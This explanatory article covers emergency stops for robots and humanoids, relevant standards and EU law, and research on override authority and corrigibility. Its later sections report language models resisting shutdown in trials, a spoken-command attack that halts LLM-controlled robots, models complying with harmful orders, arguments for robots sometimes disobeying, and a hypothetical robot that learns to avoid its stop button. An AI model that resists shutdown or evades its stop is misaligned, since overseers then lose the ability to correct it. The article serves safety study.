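A takeover works only if the robot follows the person's commands and waits for her before it resumes. An emergency stop should work even if the robot does neither. On a typical factory arm, the red button acts through circuits separate from the software that plans the movement. As long as the AI system steering the arm can't interfere with those circuits, the stop doesn't depend on whether the system would obey it. But stopping can injure someone if the arm is pressing on a person or the robot needs power to stay upright.

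### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What the machine does | May an emergency stop use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Yes |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | Yes |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | No |

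A category 0 stop is the simplest, since it needs no working software, but it isn't always the fastest. Motors without power can't brake, so the machine keeps moving until friction or mechanical brakes stop it. In a category 1 stop, the motors do the braking, which can be quicker and puts less strain on the joints. But this depends on the controller slowing the machine correctly, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set time, even if the machine is still moving.

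After a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered to hold the machine in place. It can resume immediately, but a fault could also set it moving while someone has their hands in it. For this reason, ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1.

### Buttons and sensors

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand. Under ISO 13850, a single action must be enough to trigger it, and the stop must override everything else the machine is doing. It stays in force until someone resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

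Sensors trigger a protective stop, for example when a laser scanner detects legs near the robot or a switch registers that someone has opened a gate. The stop may be category 2 if a separate safety function checks that the robot is standing still and cuts the power if it moves. In some designs the robot resumes by itself once the person has left.

Safety should depend mainly on the protective stop, because an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. ISO 13850 treats the button as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it.

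### A switch that stops the robot when you clench

Engineers sometimes have to stand beside a robot while it moves, for instance to teach it a new path. They hold an enabling switch, which has three positions:

1. Released: the robot can't move.
2. Pressed halfway: the robot can move.
3. Squeezed all the way in: the robot stops.

A frightened person may drop what she is holding or clench it. A simple trigger would stop the robot if she let go or fainted, but would keep it moving if fright or an electric shock made her clench her hand. The third position, reached by squeezing harder, stops the robot in those cases.

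When she opens her hand after clenching, the switch passes through the middle position again. The robot mustn't start moving at that moment, so she has to release the switch completely before she can enable the robot again.

The headset system did the opposite, because releasing the trigger restarted the robot, which would be dangerous for someone standing next to the arm.

An enabling switch mainly protects the person holding it. A colleague who walks up behind the robot needs her own switch or must rely on the first person to see her. The switch is also awkward to hold for someone using both hands to carry a box with the robot, though a designer could build it into a handle. Letting go of the handle should then stop the robot from walking or turning, while its arms keep supporting the box.

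### How far a robot travels before it stops

Including its delay in reacting, the distance a robot covers before it stops is

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts and *a* is its deceleration while braking. At 1.0 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.20 metres before it starts to brake and 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.45 metres in total. If a person takes one second to reach the button, the robot travels another metre.

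A sensor reacts faster than a person, but someone may still be walking towards the robot while it stops. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The robot in this example takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and in that time the person covers 1.12 metres. The sensor must detect the person at least 1.57 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

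| Robot's speed | Stopping distance | With one second to reach the button | Distance at which a sensor must detect her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.32 m | 0.59 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.45 m | 1.57 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.40 m | 3.40 m | 3.32 m |

Slowing the robot down is the easiest way to make a stop effective. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, normally limits a robot's speed to 0.25 metres per second when someone guides it from close by. At that speed, the stop button works reasonably well despite the time a person takes to react.

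### When someone is trapped

Suppose a robot arm has pinned a person's hand against a table. Most industrial arms have brakes that close when the power goes off, so that the arm doesn't drop. A category 0 stop would therefore lock the arm in place, with the hand still under it.

Keeping the power on may not help either. If a person's hand stops a robot arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre 2 centimetres short of its planned position, the arm presses on the hand with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. That force remains if the stop only freezes the planned position, but falls to zero if the robot moves the planned position back by 2 centimetres.

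Backing off along the path the arm has just taken is usually a good choice, unless somebody has since stepped into that space.

The robot could also make its arm limp. If the arm is pushing her sideways against a wall, she can then push it away. If it is on top of her, a limp arm rests its full weight on her unless the motors keep supporting it, which requires the power to stay on and the controller to have a value for the arm's weight.

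Rescuers also need a way to free a trapped person when the robot has no power. ISO 10218 requires a way to move the arm without its motors, and many arms have buttons that release the brakes. Releasing a brake can let a heavy arm fall, so rescuers may have to support it first.

### Loads and hot drinks

A gripper that needs power to squeeze will drop its load when the power goes off. A box that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, which is enough to break a toe. ISO 10218 requires designers to prevent a loss of power from releasing a load dangerously, for instance by using a spring to hold the gripper shut. But the spring would also keep squeezing if the gripper had closed on someone's fingers, so a robot that handles both boxes and people probably also needs a manual release.

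Braking hard can be dangerous when the robot carries a hot drink. During steady braking, the surface of the liquid tilts, and its slope is the braking rate divided by the acceleration of gravity. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid at the front edge rises by

4 cm × *a* / 9.81

The liquid rises 0.8 centimetres when the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and 2 centimetres at 5 metres per second squared. If the braking starts suddenly, the liquid can at first slosh to nearly twice that height.

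At the same speed and delay, braking at 5 metres per second squared would shorten the stopping distance from 0.45 to 0.30 metres. If a child is 40 centimetres in front of the robot, it should brake hard, even though the hot liquid may spill and scald someone beside it. If it detects her two metres away, it has room to stop gently. A lid on the mug would make the choice much easier by reducing the risk of a spill.

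### Robots that fall when they lose power

Stopping a humanoid robot safely is harder because it has to keep adjusting its joints to balance. A fixed arm or a wheeled factory vehicle becomes safe when it loses power, and existing standards let manufacturers certify that kind of stop. But a walking humanoid falls over without power, and there is no certified alternative yet. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap".

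A falling robot can hit someone it would never have walked into. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, and the pole can hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its base. A humanoid with limp joints would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it is still heavy and falls in an unpredictable direction.

A humanoid also can't simply brake. To stop walking, it has to put a foot far enough in front of its body to catch itself. In a common simplified model of balance, that distance is

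*v* · √(*h* / *g*)

where *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. With a centre of mass at 0.9 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot needs to step 30 centimetres ahead. At 3 metres per second it would need to step 91 centimetres ahead, and it may need several steps instead. If someone is standing where the foot has to go, the robot can't stop without hitting her or falling.

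Relying on software to keep a robot on its feet during an emergency stop weakens the independence that makes the stop reliable. The circuit behind the button can be simple and well tested, but the balancing software may be a learned policy, and it may be the part that has failed.

### Should the robot try to stay upright?

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, published in March 2026, deals with this by asking which states a robot can safely stop from. The paper calls them the safe-stoppable envelope. When someone presses the button, a fallback controller takes over and tries to bring the robot into a stable, low-risk posture. A state *s* belongs to the envelope if

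*P*(the robot reaches the stable posture without falling, starting from *s*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is the failure rate the designer will tolerate. Since a person may press the button at any moment, the robot should never leave the envelope. It may therefore have to walk more slowly than it could, or avoid turning sharply.

A better fallback controller makes the envelope larger. The method trains a neural network on data to estimate whether the robot is still inside the envelope. This estimate can be wrong, most likely in situations unlike those in the training data.

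A robot that runs or jumps will eventually leave the envelope. In mid-air, for example, it can't control its speed until it lands. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that in such states, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. The paper's software therefore decides, when the stop command arrives, whether to attempt a stop or switch to a policy for falling. It bases the decision on two estimates of whether the robot can still stop, checked over a short window so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth.

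In simulation, a Unitree G1, a fairly small commercial humanoid, stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which came from recordings of human movement that differed from the training data. At the same 3.6% failure rate, a stop button pressed once a week would fail about twice a year. Many of the starting states were probably more athletic than anything a warehouse robot does, so its failures should be rarer. However, real floors can have hazards that the simulated floor lacked, such as spilled oil, which could make failures more common.

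A humanoid that remains standing after it stops still needs power to balance. This makes it a category 2 stop, which is not allowed for emergency stops. To meet the rule, the robot has to reach a posture in which it can lose power harmlessly, such as sitting or kneeling.

### A humanoid that sits down

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit, the American company's warehouse humanoid, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed.

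Later versions of Digit carried an onboard safety computer, separate from the main control system, and used a category 1 stop. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling. Agility still put every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

Other humanoids may have had less protection. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a conference that the industry didn't even have "that easy big red button e-stop capability". Agility had an interest in saying so, since it was promoting its own safety features.

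In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI software to detect people, and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also step out of the way or stand still, depending on what it detects.

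Sitting down is sensible because a low robot has less far to fall and can't topple onto someone a metre and a half away, but it takes time. If Digit needed two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it would cover 3.2 metres before it was down. Someone coming round a corner may first appear much closer than that, and it might then be safer for the robot to stand still and keep its balance.

The robot also has to choose where to sit. It could sit on someone's foot, or on a child who has come up behind it. If it is carrying a box, its knees and the box may both come down in front of it.

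These descriptions come from the company and its video. It would take an independent test to show how often Digit 5 fails to notice a person or falls while sitting down. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

Sensors that make a robot sit also let any passer-by accidentally interrupt its work. These interruptions seem acceptable in a warehouse, but in a narrow corridor the robot might spend much of the day sitting.

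### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing close to a table at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The robot struck the tabletop and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Staff tried to hold it, but it kept dancing for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the incident happened a few weeks before the video became widely known.

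Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned or been out of control. In a statement to NBC quoted by Fox Business, the restaurant said that staff had brought the robot closer to the table at a guest's request and that "the limited space affected its movement". According to Ngo, an employee also told the Mercury News that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance.

Both explanations could be true, and neither requires a fault in the robot. A robot that follows its instructions exactly can still need stopping. Whoever chose the dance made a mistake, and the staff needed a quick way to correct it.

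It is much less clear how the staff could stop the robot. The Daily Beast describes three employees restraining it while fumbling with a remote control, whereas in Ngo's account a worker held it while trying to reach an app. Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant* reports that somebody eventually deactivated the robot and it froze mid-move. The accounts leave open whether the robot had an emergency stop button on its body, whether the staff knew of one, and whether the robot would have stayed upright if they had pressed it.

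An app is a poor emergency stop. The employee may have to find a phone, unlock it and open the right screen, and the connection may fail. A button on the robot's back might have stopped it with one press, though she would have had to reach past its swinging arms.

Cutting the power could also have made matters worse. Diners at a hot-pot restaurant cook in simmering broth at their tables, and a robot that collapsed onto a table could have scalded several people. It would have been better for the robot to lower its arms, stop its feet and sit. If it couldn't do that, keeping the dance well away from the tables would have been a more reliable precaution than any stop button.

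Staff at a Cupertino restaurant took a risk when they restrained a dancing robot by holding it, because moving joints can trap fingers. The robot later went back to work with a slower dance, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026).

### What the standards require

The first part of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and the second covers how companies install and use them. A robot must have both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and the emergency stop must take priority over all the robot's other controls. ISO 13850 adds rules for resetting and requires that an emergency stop not get in the way of freeing trapped people.

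These standards are voluntary, although manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with the law. They also don't fully cover humanoid robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots that move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial settings.

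A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. By June 2026, national standards bodies were reviewing it as a committee draft. It must pass further votes before publication, and its requirements for stopping may change.

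According to ISO, the standard will cover humanoids only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't apply in homes or restaurant dining rooms. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A dancing robot that staff steer by remote control among diners would probably be excluded for both reasons.

Research has concentrated on questions other than how to stop a robot safely. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with standards.

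### What EU law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. For a humanoid robot, these demands can conflict because the quickest way to cut power may make it fall. A manufacturer will have to show that its compromise is safe.

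The Regulation also requires that machines whose behaviour changes as they learn can be corrected at all times to keep them safe, and that they don't act beyond the task and space their manufacturer has defined. A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely and bring them into a safe position.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to override its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This wording suits robots well, since a robot that has stopped isn't necessarily safe. It doesn't specify the safe state, so it leaves open whether a humanoid should stand, kneel or lie on the floor.

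The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Not every robot contains high-risk AI. Software that detects people and stops the robot is more likely to count as high-risk than software that chooses its dance moves.

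Robot makers have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for stopping, possibly before they have ISO 25785-1's guidance on how a balancing robot can do so.

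## Whose override counts, and may a robot ever refuse it?

An emergency stop button works for anyone who presses it, whether that is a technician, a visitor or a teenager doing it for fun. Designers of robots for homes, hospitals and streets have to decide whether everyone should be able to stop the robot, and whether anyone who can stop it should also be able to tell it what to do next.

### Stopping and redirecting

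The person who notices a child's fingers in a drawer the robot is closing may be a plumber who has never met the robot's owner. If the robot had to check whether he was allowed to stop it, the drawer would close before it finished checking. If he is wrong about the danger, the robot usually loses a minute before someone restarts it.

Redirecting a robot is riskier than stopping it. Someone who pushes its arm away from a glass may push it into a person on the other side. A stranger who could give a household robot new instructions could have it unlock the front door. Redirecting also takes some knowledge of the task, such as where the box is supposed to go, whereas anyone can see that a hand is about to get trapped. So it makes sense to let everyone stop a robot but only some people redirect it.

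A compliant arm complicates the question of whose override counts, because it yields to anyone's push. But the robot can yield to a stranger while the contact lasts and still keep its plan, so it needs to identify who is pushing only before it changes the plan.

### Pranks, interrupted care and harmful stops

One objection is that people will stop robots for fun or to sabotage them. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how someone could do this to robots that use a language model to respond to speech. A warehouse robot should halt when a worker shouts "Stop the arm!", but it may also halt when an attacker feeds it the same words. Telling the model to distrust what it hears is a poor remedy because it also makes the model respond less to real warnings.

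A physical button limits pranks to people who come within reach, where others can see them. In many places, pranks also do fairly little harm. If pranksters stop a robot in a shopping centre 20 times a day for two minutes each time, it loses 40 minutes of work, which is annoying but less serious than one crushed hand.

Interrupted care is a more serious problem. Suppose a robot turns a bedridden man every few hours to prevent pressure sores, and his confused roommate stops it each time. No single stop does much harm, but after a few days the man may have a sore. The roommate should still be able to stop the robot's arm, since he may be right that it is hurting someone, but the stop should also call a nurse. The stop button for the arm shouldn't switch off a machine that helps the man breathe.

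A stop can also be dangerous, as when a humanoid falls over or a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard and spills it. A passer-by can't be expected to know which kind of stop is safest, so the button has to trigger the right one.

### Owners, users, patients, children and bystanders

A robot's owner can reasonably decide what it does in general, which rooms it enters and who else may use it. But owning a robot doesn't give someone authority over other people's bodies. If a woman buys a care robot for her father, she has no right to order it to wash him after he has refused.

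The user is whoever is working with the robot at the time, such as a guest carrying a box with it. Until the task ends, the guest should be able to steer the box and choose where to put it down, within limits the owner sets.

A patient may be neither the robot's owner nor its user, since a nurse may be operating it. The patient should still be able to stop the robot from touching her, even if the nurse wants to continue. The nurse can then talk to her or finish the job by hand. If the patient can't reach a button or speak clearly, the robot needs another override she can use, such as a switch under her fingers.

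It is harder to decide which overrides to allow a child. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Taking over the driving demands far more skill than stopping the car. A child who stops a kitchen robot causes a short delay at worst, provided the robot stops safely. On a motorway, a child's stop button should probably make the car pull over at the next safe place.

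A bystander has the least authority over the task and may know nothing about the robot. She can stop it, but she shouldn't be able to give it tasks. An encounter in Macau suggests that she needs one more power.

### A robot on a narrow pavement

On 5 March 2026, an elderly woman in Macau stopped on a narrow pavement to check her phone. A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, came up behind her and, according to Arora (2026), waited because it couldn't get past. When she turned round, its lights alarmed her, according to the Macau Daily Times article *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. She shouted at the robot, which raised its arms.

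Police said the robot hadn't touched the woman. She felt unwell and went to hospital, which later discharged her. Officers led the robot away, although CBS News reports that they insisted they "did not seize" it. They told its operator to be more careful. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau* reports that the robot was operating under a combination of programmed instructions and remote supervision.

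A stop button would not have helped her, because the robot was already standing still. She presumably wanted it to move away, which is a redirect. A bystander should therefore be able to make a robot back off, at least by a metre or two, but only if the space behind it is clear. Without that condition, a prankster could drive the robot into the road.

She also shouted at the robot rather than at the man operating it. If she didn't know someone was in charge of it, she couldn't have asked him to move it. A visible sign of who is responsible would help, though perhaps not much on a dark street.

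### When two people give different orders

If one person says "stop" and another says "carry on", the robot should normally stop, because it can start again a minute later if the stop was a mistake, but it can't undo an injury. The person in charge of the task can restart it after finding out why the other person stopped it. If the person in charge could restart it immediately from across the room, the right to stop it would give very little protection.

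Conflicting redirections are harder to handle. If one person pushes a compliant robot north while another pushes it east, it moves in a direction neither of them chose, perhaps towards a table. Following the latest command is no better, because two people can keep overruling each other, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did.

If one of the two people is the user and the other is a visitor, the robot can follow the user. If both are users, it should hold still and ask them to agree, unless one of them is trying to get it off her body, in which case it should move away from her first.

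### The guide dog at the kerb

The standard example of a justified refusal is a guide dog that stays where it is if its blind handler tells it to cross a road when a car is coming. Trainers teach dogs to do this, and handlers depend on it.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that some AI systems should be able to do the same. She draws on a 2015 paper in which Briggs and Scheutz set out a procedure for a robot to decide whether to carry out an order, taking into account competing goals, social obligations and the likely consequences of obeying. They also showed how a robot could explain its refusal.

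Explaining a refusal is useful because the robot may be missing a fact. If a robot says "I can't go forward because there's a step", the person may answer that she has put a ramp over it. If the robot froze without explanation, she would have to guess why.

In Mirsky's own account, the robot considers more than the current order. Using a method she developed with Stone, it tracks a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and infers the handler's current goal and his plan for reaching it. It then checks the plan against both goals. If it finds a conflict, it may suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order. For example, the next left turn may be safe but lead to a crossing that the handler can't manage. Suggesting another street before the turn helps him more than refusing at the crossing.

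### Levels of disobedience

Mirsky grades disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has:

| Level | Autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a serious error after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2 | Handles some sub-tasks alone | A robot vacuum refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
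| 3 | Works alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Works alone within set limits | A warehouse robot enters a forbidden zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Works alone everywhere | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

The scale helps separate a machine that declines one order from one that abandons its mission. But a higher level isn't always more intrusive. The grammar checker at level 1 changes a user's document against her stated wishes, while the vacuum at level 2 just stays where it is. The grammar example also fits badly with Mirsky's description of level 1, because that description leaves the final decision on a correction to the user.

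She puts the guide dog at level 2 when it refuses to cross, and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. For a machine in the same room as a person, the difference between refusing to move and pulling the person matters more than how much autonomy the machine has.

### Declining to act and using force

A guide dog that refuses to cross the road is withholding its help, while one that pulls its handler sideways is moving his body. When the dog only refuses, the handler can still let go of the harness and cross on his own, however unwise that would be.

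As a simple test, a robot is using force if it stops a person from doing something she could do if it weren't there. A robot that won't carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler isn't using force, because she can still carry the pan herself. If it keeps hold of a bottle while she pulls on it, it is using force even though its hand hasn't moved, because she can't drink. The same is true if it stands in a doorway to keep someone indoors.

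The test works less well when a person depends on the machine. A powered wheelchair that refuses to drive down a steep ramp is only declining to act, but its user may be unable to go anywhere without it. The chair should at least let her go in every other direction and help her call someone.

False alarms are a strong reason to treat a robot's use of force differently from its refusal to move. Suppose a guide robot's handler tells it to cross a road 1,000 times, and on one of those occasions a car is coming. If the robot detects the car but also raises a false alarm 1% of the time, it will give about ten false alarms for each real one. Standing still each time would make the handler wait needlessly ten times, but if the robot drags him backwards instead, he may well fall and break a wrist on one of those occasions.

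This doesn't rule out force altogether. Most people would want a robot to pull them out of the path of a car, just as they would want a stranger to. The danger should be immediate and serious, the robot should use no more force than it needs, and it should let go as soon as the danger passes.

Mirsky recommends studying disobedience in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before trying it in law enforcement. Police in at least one city, Hangzhou in China, have so far kept robots out of the use of force. Fifteen humanoid robots began directing traffic there in May 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that human officers still handle enforcement.

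### Robots that refuse too little

Language models that control robots currently seem to obey harmful orders too readily. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven leading models with harmful instructions. The models refused 73% of the instructions as text requests, but only 18–25% when controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

On a real robot, six models that commanded hand positions refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that commanded joint angles refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

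The models sometimes missed the hazard, sometimes named it without working out its consequences, and sometimes recognised it and acted anyway. When they refused, it was often because they couldn't reliably identify an object. That is a bad reason for a guide robot to stop at a kerb, because it might cross once it had identified the car.

These results support teaching robots to refuse harmful orders more often, but not letting them refuse to stop. The dog at the kerb, the vacuum and a robot that won't carry hot oil all end up doing nothing, which is compatible with an order to stop. A robot that refuses to stop keeps moving against someone's wishes. The main exception is a robot that can't stop safely yet, such as a humanoid halfway down a flight of stairs. It may need to take another step or two, but it must then stop.

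### The off-switch game

A designer could try to build a robot that has its own reasons to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when this would work. In their model, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
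3. Tell the person what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a tidying robot finds a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if they are tax records. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that they are rubbish. If it acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If the robot asks someone who never makes a mistake, she lets it throw out rubbish and stops it from throwing out tax records. The average result is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so asking is clearly best. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

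Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps because the robot learns about the action's value from the person's decision. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing and could do at least as well by choosing for itself.

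### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The robot throws out the rubbish in 80% of the cases where it should, and the tax records in 20% of the cases where it shouldn't:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

Asking is still the best option. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, the order changes.

| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
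|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask a person who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

When the robot is 95% sure, her mistakes about rubbish lose 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 on average, while her correct decisions about tax records save only 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8. The robot does better by 1.1 if it doesn't ask her. With these payoffs, it has no reason to ask her once it is more than about 89% sure. For someone who errs 5% of the time, the cutoff is about 97%.

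A flat error rate is a simplification. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who wrongly stops a +10 action 20% of the time would let a −20 action through only about 6% of the time. If the probability that the action is good is 95%, asking her is worth about 7.5, which is still less than the 8.5 from acting without asking.

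They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve:

Δ = *σ*² · *s* − |*μ*| · *c*

Here Δ is how much better deferring is than taking the robot's own best option. The robot's average estimate of the action's value is *μ*, and *σ*² measures its uncertainty about that value. The person's sensitivity, *s*, is how sharply her chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and she is good at telling good actions from bad ones.

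Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this argument is about limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

### What uncertainty can and can't do

A designer might respond by making the robot very unsure of itself, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is of little use. A tidying robot that asked about every crumb would be safe, but it would save its owner little work.

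*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The papers show that uncertainty isn't enough, because at 95% the robot was still uncertain but had a reason not to ask.

The game is also limited to one person and one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second person to future work, so the game doesn't cover disputes such as one between a nurse and a patient. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get information elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, look for that information and then decide for itself.

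The game counts only outcomes, but a patient's authority over her own body doesn't depend on how often she makes good decisions.

### Obedience and missing information

Milli and colleagues extend the argument from off switches to orders in general. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants and then does what seems best. If she sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot can do better in the long run, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

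This assumes that the robot has the right list of things she might care about. If the list leaves out laptops, for example, the robot may conclude that an order to go round one is a mistake. In simulations, a robot whose list was too short disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant items to the list made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

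Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect a list that is too short. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, even if it disagrees with them. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were all it knew about her preferences. With a complete list, it nearly always should have. If it often wouldn't have, something is probably missing from the list, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

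### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot's programming may be wrong in ways that neither uncertainty nor this test would reveal. Suppose a robot's software treats "stop" and "slow down" as the same order. The robot sees a person give that order repeatedly, predicts her perfectly and passes the test, but later slows down whenever she tells it to stop.

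Carey also works through a case in which a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the person values. In one robot out of ten, the sign error makes the −50 look like +54, so the robot gambles whatever the person says. That leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best.

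Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the robot decides whether to comply, because the faulty robot still expects +54. But if the designer has hard-coded the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts to gamble. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which she could press the button. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Matching the reward it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward, because the robot will avoid the button for even a tiny gain.

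*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no robot that maximises a single score can meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every situation the paper's proof covers. It proposes separate scores ranked in strict priority, so that the robot considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements. This would stop a robot from ignoring a shutdown order to score higher on a task such as tidying a kitchen, but the software must still recognise the order.

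### A stop that doesn't depend on the robot's reasoning

Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that overrides everything else. The robot should also have no reason to damage or ignore the module, and some small reason to keep it. On a factory arm, the separate circuits behind the emergency stop already serve as this module.

Language models controlling a robot prevented their own shutdown in some trials, according to Palisade Research's *Technical Report*. However, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced such resistance in a software test to unclear instructions. Clearer instructions are worthwhile, but a person whose sleeve is caught in a robot's elbow shouldn't have to rely on their wording to stop it.

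An unreliable stop also discourages people from using it. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person who can try to take control from a machine but succeeds only with probability *p*. If trying takes effort *h* and the machine hasn't asked her to take over, it is worth trying only when her control would save at least *h* / *p*. If *h* is 0.3, her control must save at least about 0.33 when attempts succeed 90% of the time, and at least 3 when they succeed 10% of the time.

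Separate circuits don't prevent a robot from avoiding its stop button. Without anything like a wish to survive, a robot that learns to finish jobs quickly might find that it is interrupted less in empty rooms, and start choosing routes that keep it away from people. Its stop button would still pass inspection, but nobody would be close enough to press it. Designers can reduce this risk by not counting interruptions against the robot when it learns, and by checking whether it spends less time near people than its work requires.
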